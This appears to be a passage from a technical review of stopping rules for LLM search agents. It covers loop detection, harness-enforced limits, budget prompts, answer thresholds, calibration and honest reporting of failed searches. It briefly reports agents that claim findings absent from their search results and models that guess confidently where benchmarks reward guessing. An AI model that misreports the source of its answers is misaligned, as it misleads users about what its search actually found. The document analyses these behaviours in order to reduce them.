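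*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Here it estimates the total number of relevant documents, with a range of uncertainty. The optimistic version of the rule divides the number of relevant documents found so far by the estimate, while the conservative version divides it by the top of the range and so stops later. Both versions require people to judge more than 100 documents before a review can stop.

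*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recommends sampling when reviewers need a statistical guarantee, as in some legal cases, but notes that heuristic rules apply more widely. A random sample would be almost useless to a search agent looking for a single fact. If 300 passages drawn at random from an index of 21 million do not contain the answer, up to 210,000 passages (1% of the index) could still contain it, at 95% confidence. Recall rules are more useful when the user asks for a complete list.

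*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a few large, high-quality studies often dominate a review's conclusions. Its more recent approach, which is closer to what most search agents need, is to stop the review once there is enough evidence for the decision that depends on it. An agent that has found a reliable page naming the Chelt can stop without finding every other page that mentions the river. But this helps only after a successful search, so an agent that has found nothing still needs to estimate what the next query might find.

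### What a builder can estimate

To decide when to stop searching, a builder needs only the chance that the next query will succeed, and can calculate it from logs without knowing *p* or *d*. For example, the builder can take the runs in which the first five queries failed and count how often the sixth found the answer. If it did so in 60 of 1,000 such runs, the chance is 0.06 and the query is worth 0.05.

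*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough version of this calculation. In its experiment, the *Search-R1* agent had a fixed number of searches for each of 200 questions.

| Searches allowed | Correct answers (%) | Gain as a share of the questions previously wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5 | – |
| 1 | 34.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 1.9 |

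With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the third search is barely worthwhile and the fourth is not. This estimate is uncertain because the third search added only six correct answers. Using the same search limit for every question is also wasteful. With hindsight, the researchers could have stopped searching at the right point for each question and removed a quarter of the agent's usual searches without losing any correct answers.

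Logs overstate the value of late queries if the agent tends to give up on hopeless questions, because only the promising ones get that far. A builder can correct for this by making the agent continue on a random sample of questions. To say how likely it is that the answer is absent, the builder also needs the following estimates:

- *p* is the share of similar questions whose answers people can find in the source by any means. It should be estimated separately for different kinds of question.
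- *d* is the success rate of queries on questions whose answers are known to be in the source. Stone and colleagues capped their sensors' detection rates at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in earlier searches.
- The unreachable share is the proportion of those known answers that the agent still hasn't found when further queries have stopped helping. Some may merely be very hard to find, but this makes little difference to the decision.

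Another query can add computing costs and make the user wait longer. The value of an answer depends on the user and can't be determined from logs.

A builder can also tailor the estimates to each question. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) estimates the uncertainty from the model's confidence or with a trained predictor, then gives the estimate to the agent to weigh against the cost of exploring further. *Knowing When to Quit* applies the idea to mathematical reasoning without search. At each step, a small model uses the main model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The main model stops when the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining.

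In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a looser score that combines signs of progress with a penalty based on the remaining budget, then divides the result by the action's cost. They state that the score is not a Bayesian probability. It still improved overall results on four sets of multi-step questions, mostly because of the budget penalty.

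All these estimates can be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives examples in which the best search plan according to the searcher's beliefs is not the best one in reality. Recalculating the stopping point with a few plausible values, as in the first table, shows how much an error would change it.

### Where the model breaks down

In the model, the agent recognizes the answer and never accepts a false one. In practice, each query may return a misleading passage. Suppose each query has a 3% chance of leading the agent to accept a wrong answer, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Another query is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.08 instead of 0.05, so the agent should stop after six misses instead of seven. If wrong answers do ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.35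 and the agent shouldn't search at all.

A query can also be useful without finding the answer. A page about Cheltenham's parks might mention the Chelt without calling it a river, and a search for that name is much more likely to succeed than the earlier ones. When the agent learns better search terms, *d* rises, and a rule based only on the next query can stop too early. In a question with several steps, repeated misses may mean that an earlier step went wrong. If the agent has mistaken the composer's birthplace, more queries about rivers in the wrong town won't help, and it should recheck the birthplace.

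Misses may also come from a temporary fault. Zhang and colleagues' tests include sources that fail for the first one, two or three results and then recover. No query can succeed while a source is down, so those misses are not evidence of whether it contains the answer, and the agent should leave them out of *n*.

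## Getting an agent to follow a stopping rule

A developer can calculate when another search is no longer worthwhile, but the agent may keep searching anyway. Stating a budget or stopping rule in the prompt changes when agents stop, but few agents stop because their results have been useless. It works better for the harness to count useless results and remove the search tool after too many, though this can also end a search that was about to succeed.

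### Spotting a loop

An agent stuck in a loop repeats or rewords its queries and learns nothing new. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress who went to prison with her second husband for producing a play. It kept sending generic queries about actresses and prosecuted plays. After 89 steps it had found none of the seven relevant documents, and it gave no answer.

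The researchers followed seven agents through their searches. Most agents' accuracy leveled off early in the run, but two kept improving gradually, so a long run is not necessarily a loop. A builder can log four signs after each search:

| Sign | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Compare the query and its filters with all earlier ones | Reworded queries |
| Query similarity | Compare the embeddings of this query and the previous one | Different wordings that return the same pages |
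| Share of new documents | Divide the documents not seen before by all those returned | New documents that are irrelevant |
| Unmet parts of the question | Score each condition 1 if the evidence covers it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if not, then average | Errors by the model that does the scoring |

Soudani and colleagues tested the last three. The share of new documents was best at identifying searches that found a new relevant document, and query similarity was worst. Part of this advantage is built in, because a search that returns no new documents can't return a new relevant one.

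A broken tool may return a different irrelevant passage every time, so the share of new documents stays at 100%. Detecting the failure requires judging whether the passages help. The agent can make that judgment itself, but it may not act on it.

### Judging results useless and searching on

Zhang and colleagues studied this gap with 300 two-step questions from HotpotQA. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions, including its final answer. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's collection.

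Each question was run under six patterns of tool behavior. The tool worked throughout, failed throughout, worked for two results and then failed, or recovered after one, two or three failures. An agent that gives up at the first bad result does poorly when the tool recovers, and one that never gives up wastes its whole budget when the tool doesn't recover.

An agent succeeded only if it gave the right answer, even if that answer came from memory. An honest "not found" therefore counts as a failure in the success rates below, and the study is mainly useful for learning what makes agents stop.

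To record an agent's judgments without influencing it, the researchers copied the conversation after each result and asked the copy whether that result was useful. The copy gave a one-word answer, which the acting agent never saw. Agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. When a paragraph with the necessary facts first appeared, four of the five models compared called it useful at least 77% of the time.

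Yet after five useless judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered one of 292, and Search-R1 answered 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped more often than the others, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where a second run had produced five such judgments.

Stopping the search would often have led to a correct answer. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without that intervention, it answered only one of them.

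Overestimating the value of another search doesn't fully explain why models fail to stop. The researchers asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering.

### Separating the evidence from the clock

An agent that stops and answers after five useless results may be doing so because it always answers at the fifth step, whatever it has read. If its tool fails from the start, such an agent will always answer after five useless results and never after two, so it will look as if it responds to the evidence.

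Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories in which the agent had judged every result useless with histories, at the same step, in which it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their score is the chance of answering in the first kind of history minus the chance in the second. An agent that stops based only on the step number scores zero, and one that stops because of a long run of useless results scores above zero.

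A negative score is harder to interpret, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each additional useless result. For the three small models without help, each one lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. When the harness enforced a stopping rule, each one raised it by 15 to 17 points.

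The table shows how different prompts and rules affected three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Success is averaged over the models and the six patterns.

| What the researchers added | Success (%) | Same-step difference in answering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1 | −11 to −2 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 30.2 | −32 to −16 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | 30.4 | −31 to +9 |
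| Permission, a budget and a counter | 36.8 | −20 to −10 |
| The same, with a price per search | 36.7 | −19 to −17 |
| A visible count of useless results | 35.1 | −24 to −14 |
| A stopping rule enforced by the harness | 34.6 | +33 to +37 |
| A budget and the enforced rule | 39.7 | +20 to +27 |

Permitting an agent to stop doesn't specify when it should. When given permission, Qwen3-8B often stopped too soon. In cases where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

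The budget prompt said the agent had eight actions and that a missing answer counted as wrong. This gave it a reason to answer by the deadline, but no reason to answer sooner. When the tool failed throughout, the small models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. With 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Tool calls roughly doubled, but success did not improve.

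The price prompt added a cost of 0.05 per search to the same budget, but the small models still mostly answered at the deadline. They apparently didn't lower their estimate of the next search's value after each miss.

The harness showed the agent its latest judgment and the number of useless results in a row, so the agent didn't have to keep track, and prompted it to weigh continuing against answering. The models still didn't base their decision to stop on the count. Qwen2.5-7B got many more answers right, but by stopping early regardless of the results.

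Stating the rule in words partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, but the other two small models often answered before the rule applied. A reasoning mode also led to early stops. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool failed throughout, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result.

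The researchers conclude that the agents lack a step that turns accumulated judgments into a decision. Their experiments make several simpler explanations less likely, such as a misjudged result or an unknown deadline, but don't show why the models fail to take this step.

### Letting the harness stop the search

In the enforced version, the harness counts consecutive useless results and resets the count to zero after a useful one. When the count reaches five, the harness tells the agent that it can no longer search and must give a final answer.

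| Model | Tool fails throughout: unaided (%) | Tool fails throughout: enforced rule (%) | All six patterns: unaided (%) | All six patterns: budget prompt (%) | All six patterns: enforced rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 15.3 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 26.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
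| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 50.1 | – | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 40.0 | 51.0 | 63.2 | – | 65.3 |

The rule raised success for every model when the tool failed throughout. Sonnet's small overall gain could be due to chance. The rule also kept the stopping point from moving with the budget, and the larger models still typically answered at the sixth action when they were allowed 16. The small models did one to three points worse when the harness received "useless" signals at random, so the gains came partly from the timing of the judgments.

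A budget prompt did as well as the enforced rule for three of the four models tested with both, and better for Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early. On 200 questions, Haiku answered 66.3% correctly with a price prompt and 61.1% under the enforced rule, although the price runs also benefited from fixes for badly formatted replies. If searches are cheap and the budget never changes, a prompt may be enough. The enforced rule is more useful when a large budget would otherwise lead to a long, useless search.

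Under the rule, Search-R1's success rate over all six patterns rose from 40.3% to 42.7%. But when the tool failed throughout, the share of runs that ended without a properly formatted answer rose from 3% to 12%. Search-R1 was trained to search and answer in a particular format, which may explain why it coped badly when the harness removed the tool. The harness therefore needs a fallback for agents that don't reply properly afterwards.

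The threshold also needs tuning. The researchers set it at five useless results, using sources that recovered after at most three failures. When a source recovered after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before the first good result. Success then fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B.

Real failed searches often return on-topic pages, which are harder to recognize as useless than paragraphs from another question. So the researchers also returned the question's own pages with every supporting fact removed. The models called these pages useless 76–97% of the time, and the count reset whenever they mistakenly called one useful. The rule still helped a little, but the budget prompt helped more. Qwen3-32B answered 22.7% of questions correctly unaided, 25.3% with the rule and 35.3% with the budget prompt.

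Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five short model calls per question. Zhang and colleagues tried two cheaper methods:

- A keyword reader looks for a judgment in the first two sentences of the agent's reasoning. It matched the enforced rule's success to within about one point for three models. It did little for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes a judgment.
- A word-overlap check calls a result useless if it contains fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. Overall it did about as well as the agent's own judgments. But when the bad results were on topic, Llama-3.1-8B got only 6.0% right with it, compared with 14.0% using its own judgments and 4.7% unaided.

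The harness can also remove one search tool and leave another available. In one test, the agents had a slower backup tool that always worked, with instructions to use it if the main tool wasn't useful. Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on 17% of questions, and answered 5.0% correctly when the main tool failed throughout. When the harness disabled the main tool after five useless results, Llama's accuracy rose to 22.3%.

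### Redirecting an agent before stopping it

A stuck agent may benefit more from a better query than from stopping. Soudani and colleagues built a controller that chooses whether to intervene, stop the agent or let it continue. The controller is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads the signs of a loop and its own earlier decisions after each search. It has no fixed thresholds, but its instructions give the most weight to the share of new documents.

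When the controller intervenes, it uses a separate prompt to have the model explain why the search is stuck and write a very different query. The harness runs that query and adds the result to the agent's history. The controller should stop the search only if several interventions have failed and the search is returning almost no new documents.

In the search for the actress, the controller's model inferred political repression from the prosecution. It tried Turkey without success, then Greece under the military junta. The second query found five relevant documents, and the agent identified Tzeni Karezi after 13 steps.

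On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller raised accuracy by an average of about three points across the seven agents and cut searches by 14 per question. Tongyi-DeepResearch improved most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, while its searches fell from 77.8 to 33.6. One agent that tended to stop too early searched more often with the controller.

Some of the gain may come from Sonnet 4.5 writing better queries than the smaller agents could. But the two agents that already used Sonnet 4.5 as their main model also gained more than three points each. All the questions had answers, so the results don't show how the controller would handle a search that cannot succeed.

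Redirecting an agent can add many steps when the collection lacks a fact it needs. In one failure, the agent had correctly identified the actor Edward Norton, but one clue depended on which university a film director had attended, and the collection didn't contain that fact. The controller kept suggesting new angles for about 30 steps, and the agent finished after 63 steps, compared with 32 without the controller.

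The controller can also stop too soon. In another run, the agent had essentially found the right film, *Lipstick*, and was making a last check. The controller stopped the run because the check returned nothing new, and the final reply did not name the film. The risk was greater when the researchers ran the controller without one of its signals, the share of new documents. GLM-4.7 then made 14.7 searches per question instead of 36.8, and its accuracy fell from 34.9% to 26.9%.

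### Budget counters and training for a budget

A budget counter can make an agent search more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed each tool result with a short message containing the number of calls used and remaining and an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. They also explained in an initial prompt how to search when the budget was plentiful or tight.

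The plain agents in this study often stopped early. With up to 100 searches available on BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14.

| Budget per tool | Counter | Correct answers (%) | Searches used | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | No | 12.6 | 14.2 | 9.9 |

With a budget of ten, the agent with the counter matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a budget of 100 and cost 31% less. But it searched more and cost more than the plain agent with the same budget of ten. The extra searching and cost are reasonable when the answer exists. On a question with no answer, a reminder to use the remaining budget could prolong the search, which would be consistent with how answers moved to the deadline in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

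Training can teach one agent to work with different search budgets. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained models with a counter and a prompt to consider whether another search was worthwhile. During this phase, they lowered the budget from five searches to one. They then removed the counter and gave only the total at the start. In this second phase, they trained more often on the budgets where the model was doing worst.

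With a budget of five, their Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 43.1% on seven question sets, against 40.3% for the next-best method. On one of these sets, its accuracy kept rising up to a budget of eight, which was not used in training. On HotpotQA with a budget of six, it gave 0.35 correct answers per search, compared with 0.21 for Search-R1.

Sun and colleagues compared two Qwen3-4B agents, one trained with a reward for unused searches and one without. To discourage premature stopping, the first agent received this reward only if its answer was correct. It missed 77 questions that the second answered correctly, and it had searches left on 41 of those. It also correctly answered 417 questions that the second missed. However, neither agent earned credit for abstaining, so an agent that has found nothing still has a reason to guess.

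A fixed penalty for every search can ruin training. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that training only for correct answers eventually made about half of all searches redundant, meaning the agent already had enough evidence. When they subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each search, the model stopped making necessary searches, and its performance collapsed after about 250 training steps.

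One training method compares the model's attempts with and without the search tool. If the model can reliably answer from memory, it loses points for every search. If it needs to search, it loses points only for searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only once the model has learned to search well. The resulting Qwen2.5-7B agent made 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% correctly, while the most accurate competitor made 2.19 searches and answered 49.8% correctly.

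This method gives an agent no incentive to stop a hopeless search. The penalty applies only to correct answers, so when no attempt at a question succeeds, there is nothing to penalize.

### Duplicate-query nudges and progress records

A duplicate-query nudge is the simplest control. The harness compares each new query with earlier ones and, if it finds a match, replies with something like "You already ran this search. Try another approach or report what is missing." It can return the earlier result instead of running the search again.

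There is little direct evidence that such a nudge changes what agents do next. The controller's interventions are similar, but they supply a new query instead of just asking for one. Showing the small models a count of useless results had little effect on when they stopped, so a warning alone may not work. A check for exact matches misses reworded queries, while a check for similar queries may block a small change that would have worked. The harness should also exempt repeats that follow a temporary server error.

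Another way to prevent repetition is to keep a record of progress. *G-ReAct* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns each question into a graph of the things to find and the conditions that link them. After each round of searching, a model updates a list of verified facts, candidate answers and unmet conditions. The next round starts from this record instead of the full history, with a note not to look up the verified facts again.

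On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult search questions in Chinese, this raised the accuracy of three existing models by 2.5 to 6.6 points. The models made only 6% to 8% fewer tool calls, so the record seems to have helped more with choosing searches than with ending them. When the rounds run out, the system answers with the candidate that meets the most conditions. That candidate may be only a partial match, which an honest agent should report as unconfirmed. The system also never drops a candidate once it has rated it highly, so an early mistake could persist.

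### Eight queries and what each control would do

In this invented log, an agent must find the river that runs through the birthplace of the composer of *The Planets*. The index includes the birthplace of the composer, Holst, but nothing about the river. The agent can run up to ten searches, each of which returns five pages.

| | Query | Result | New pages | Useless results in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
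| 1 | composer of The Planets birthplace | Holst, born in Cheltenham | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | river Cheltenham | Five pages about cricket | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | which river flows through Cheltenham | The same five pages | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Cheltenham river name | Four of the cricket pages and one about horse racing | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | river Cheltenham | The same five pages as query 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Cheltenham geography | Three pages about schools and two about cricket | 3 | 5 |
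| 7 | river Gloucestershire | Four pages about the Severn at Gloucester and one about cricket | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | River Severn Cheltenham | The same five pages as query 7 | 0 | 7 |

The next table gives the likely effect of each control, based on its design and the results above.

| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Exact-duplicate nudge | Catches query 5 but misses the rewordings in queries 3 and 4 |
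| Retrieval-aware controller | Intervenes around query 4 or 5, perhaps with "Cheltenham floods", and may still be trying new angles at query 8 |
| Budget counter | Shows two searches left after query 8, which the agent may well use |
| Training for varying budgets | Leads the agent to stop sooner, but probably with a guess |
| Progress record | Keeps Cheltenham as a verified fact and the river as unmet, but may finally offer the Severn as the best candidate |
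| Enforced rule | Removes the search tool after query 6 |

The enforced rule is the only one that reliably ends this search before the budget runs out. However, its count overstates the evidence, because queries 2, 3 and 5 returned identical pages. A builder could count only useless results that include new pages, but the count would then reach only four by query 8, and the agent would still be searching. It might work better to have repeated pages trigger a different query and to use the run of useless results to limit the whole search.

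The count also depends on how the agent judges pages that are nearly relevant. If it had searched for Gloucestershire's rivers at query 4 and judged the pages about the Severn useful, the count would have restarted and the rule would not have stopped the search within eight queries. A separate cap on the total number of searches would stop the agent in that case. Whichever limit ends the search, the harness should let the agent report that it didn't find the river, because an agent that has to give an answer may name the Severn.

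## Deciding what to tell the user when the search ends

When a search ends without clear evidence, the agent must choose whether to answer or abstain. The choice depends on how likely its best answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Where the answer came from also matters, because a user who asked for a search will assume it came from the results.

### The answer threshold

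Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If the agent's answer is right with probability *c*, answering scores *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*c* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and the agent should answer if its confidence exceeds 0.5. With *k* = 3, its confidence must exceed 0.75. Suppose the agent gives the Chelt a 0.6 chance of being Cheltenham's river. Over 100 questions at that confidence, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong, scoring 20 points with *k* = 1 and −60 with *k* = 3.

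If *k* = 0, any guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks work this way. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. A search tool doesn't change this, because a model whose search has failed still gains by guessing.

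They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same rule rearranged. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Some national exams, such as India's JEE, have long deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so beforehand.

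In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues call such tests "open rubric" evaluations and use them to see whether a model abstains more when errors are penalized more. A builder can do the same with a search agent by running the same set of failed searches twice, once with *k* = 1 in the prompt and once with *k* = 3. If the agent abstains equally often both times, it is probably ignoring the penalty.

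The rule assumes that abstaining is worth nothing, but a good report of a failed search has some value. If that value is *b*, the threshold rises to (*k* + *b*)/(1 + *k*). For example, if *b* is 0.2, the threshold becomes 0.6 with *k* = 1 and 0.8 with *k* = 3.

### Estimating confidence after a search

The *c* in the formula is the chance that the agent's current best answer is right. The chance that the source contains an answer the agent hasn't found is separate and matters when deciding whether to keep searching.

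In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained confidence estimates from the models themselves in two ways. With open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. That many calls would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked each of these models for its two most likely answers and a probability for each answer.

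Developers have to check these confidence scores against results. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The check should use failed searches only, because good calibration on successful searches can hide overconfidence on failed ones. Joren and colleagues suspect that retrieved text makes models more confident even when it doesn't help. When they added retrieved passages, the share of questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop may be justified, since the passages often contained the answer.

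A simple correction is to collect a few hundred failed searches with known answers, group them by the model's stated confidence, and count how many answers in each group were right. If the model was right 55% of the time when it stated 0.9, the builder should use 0.55 as *c*. That is high enough to answer when *k* = 1 but not when *k* = 3.

### Sufficient context as a test of the evidence

An agent can be confident in an answer that its search didn't support, so Joren and colleagues test the evidence separately. A question has "sufficient context" if the retrieved text contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. The formal definition requires that some answer be plausible given the text. The person or model applying the test doesn't need to know the correct answer.

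In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

In the search for Holst's river, a page that gives his birthplace and five pages about cricket are insufficient, however sure the model is about the Chelt. A page wrongly stating that the Severn runs through Cheltenham would complete a sufficient context, because the test doesn't ask whether the text is true. The agent therefore needs both tests:

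| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | Answer and cite the source | Say what the source states and why it may be wrong |
| Insufficient context | Label the answer as coming from memory, or abstain | Abstain and report the failed search |

A language model can apply the definition fairly well. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the human labels on 81%, but a deployed agent can't use this method because it has no reference answer.

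Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many right answers. The larger models in the study, all from 2024, correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. The researchers think memory explains most of these correct answers, though lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and labeling errors also contributed.

They therefore trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the stated confidence together. The system abstains when the predicted risk of a wrong answer exceeds a level the builder chooses. At the same share of questions answered, the combined method was more accurate than confidence alone by over ten percentage points for Gemma 27B in the best case on HotpotQA, and by over five for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step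 questions on which the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

The study gave each model one fixed set of passages. For a search agent, the test should cover everything retrieved during the run, since the birthplace and the river may come from different searches.

### Answering from memory

Withholding remembered answers can do more harm than good for a user who only wants the fact, as Chandradevan and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.5. A model's memory can also be more accurate than its search results. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-step science questions, describes models that answered correctly without documents but wrongly after retrieving some. It suggests that misleading passages led them to abandon correct answers, or that fragmented evidence lowered their confidence in those answers.

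But memory is reliable only for some questions. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests, the two newer Claude models were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on 43% when the evidence was missing. With *k* = 1, answering them all loses four points per 100 questions, so the agent should answer only questions it is confident about. Memory is even less useful for recent, obscure or private facts.

Permission to use memory can also make an agent skip the search. *The Library Theorem* (2026) had a model look up values in a collection of pages. The model followed the steps and found the right page when the content was unfamiliar, but with encyclopedia content, accuracy collapsed in the larger collections, and a typical run opened one page or none. The paper attributes this to the model recalling a plausible answer before it has finished looking. A builder can reduce this risk by permitting answers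 from memory only after the search has ended.

The strongest reason to abstain is that the user may take a remembered answer for a finding. A label is a possible compromise:

> "I didn't find the river in the sources I searched. From memory, I think it is the River Chelt, but nothing I retrieved confirms this."

Labeling the answer addresses the objection if the label is true and the user notices it. The agent may mislabel its answers, since *Search-R1* often described findings that were not in its search results. The harness can check whether any retrieved passage contains the answer and add the label if none does. A passage can contain the right name without supporting the answer, so the sufficiency test is a better check where it is practical.

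Users may overlook a label that gives an answer's origin, or lose it when they copy an answer such as "River Chelt" into a document. The label is also lost when a program reads only the answer field. It should therefore be in the same sentence as the answer, and a structured reply should have a required field for the origin.

A label may reduce the harm of a wrong answer by prompting the user to check it. If the label lowers *k* from 3 to 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the agent can offer the Chelt at 0.6 confidence. If only half of users heed the label, the average *k* is 2 and the threshold is 0.67, so the agent should abstain. A builder can find out how many users heed the label by asking a sample of them afterwards where the answer came from.

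Answering from memory, and labelling the answer as such, is a sensible default for stable public facts. It doesn't help someone who needs a source, such as a lawyer citing a case. If the agent has a search left, it should search for the remembered name before answering, because a search for "River Chelt" may find a page that "river Cheltenham" missed.

### Harnesses that force an answer

Some harnesses prevent abstention by removing the tools near the end of the budget and requiring an answer. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, built one for an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. It allows about 42 tool calls and, as the budget runs down, sends the agent up to three warnings to stop rechecking, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer.

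The test of the warnings used 217 questions that another model had failed to answer before its budget ran out. With the warnings, accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 35.0% without them, and the agent used about 12% fewer tokens. The warnings may not have been the only difference between the two conditions, as intended. Without them, 29 runs exhausted the budget and returned nothing, which a forced answer should have prevented, so forced answering may also have been turned off in that condition.

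The researchers counted unanswered runs as wrong. Their percentages imply the following counts, from which the two scores can be calculated:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 76 | 109 | 32 | −33 | −251 |
| With warnings | 95 | 122 | 0 | −27 | −271 |

The warnings added 19 right answers and 13 wrong ones, which raises the score if the penalty *k* is below about 1.5 and lowers it if *k* is higher. With either penalty in the table, the agent would have scored higher in both conditions by abstaining on all 217 questions, for a score of zero.

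Accuracy can't show that forcing the agent to answer is better for users, because an unanswered question already counts as wrong and a guess can't lower the score. Even a random choice among five options is right a fifth of the time. Every question also had an answer among the options, so the test left out the cases in which a forced answer is bound to be wrong. And the test compared forced answers only with no reply at all. To show a benefit to users, the researchers would have to compare forced answers with reports of what the agent had found, and penalize wrong answers.

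*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores several lines of search at once. If the budget runs out before any line has produced an answer, the harness picks the most promising one and requires the model to answer using only the evidence gathered there. That should discourage answers from memory, but the model has no way to report that the evidence is insufficient. The scoring again gives no credit for abstaining.

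The paper also proves that, with a large enough budget, the system will almost certainly reach an answer if some line of search makes steady progress toward one. When the source lacks the answer, that condition can hold only if the model counts irrelevant results as progress.

A harness can guarantee the user a reply without forcing the model to answer the question. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) set aside part of an agent's budget so that even a hard stop leaves a written handoff. A search harness could use such a reserve for a final call in which the model may give a sourced answer, an answer labelled as coming from memory, or a report of the failed search. If the model returns none of these, the harness can assemble a basic report from its log.

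### What a report should contain

Systematic reviewers already have standards for describing a search. Under PRISMA-S, a 2021 checklist, they should name every database, copy out each search strategy exactly as run, and state any limits, the date of each search and the number of records found. Others can then judge the search and repeat it.

A search agent's report needs much of the same information. It should also describe near matches and unmet conditions, because the user usually wants one answer rather than a set of studies. The examples below come from the search for Holst's river.

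| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | "I found the composer's birthplace, Cheltenham, but not the river." |
| Sources and their dates | "A copy of Wikipedia from 2018" |
| Queries and filters | "'river Cheltenham', 'Cheltenham geography', no filters" |
| Date of the search | "4 December 2026" |
| Near matches | "The Severn flows through Gloucester, which is nearby." |
| Unmet conditions | "No page says that the Severn runs through Cheltenham." |
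| Cause, if known | "I can't tell whether the article is missing or my queries missed it." |
| Next step | "A map of Cheltenham should show the river." |

The agent should give separate dates for the source and the search, because a user who sees only today's date may think a 2018 copy is up to date.

The harness should fill in the sources, queries and dates from its log, since the model may get them wrong. The model can write the rest of the reply. After a long run of, say, 40 queries, the reply should summarize them and link to the full list, so that the user can learn that the search failed without reading them all.

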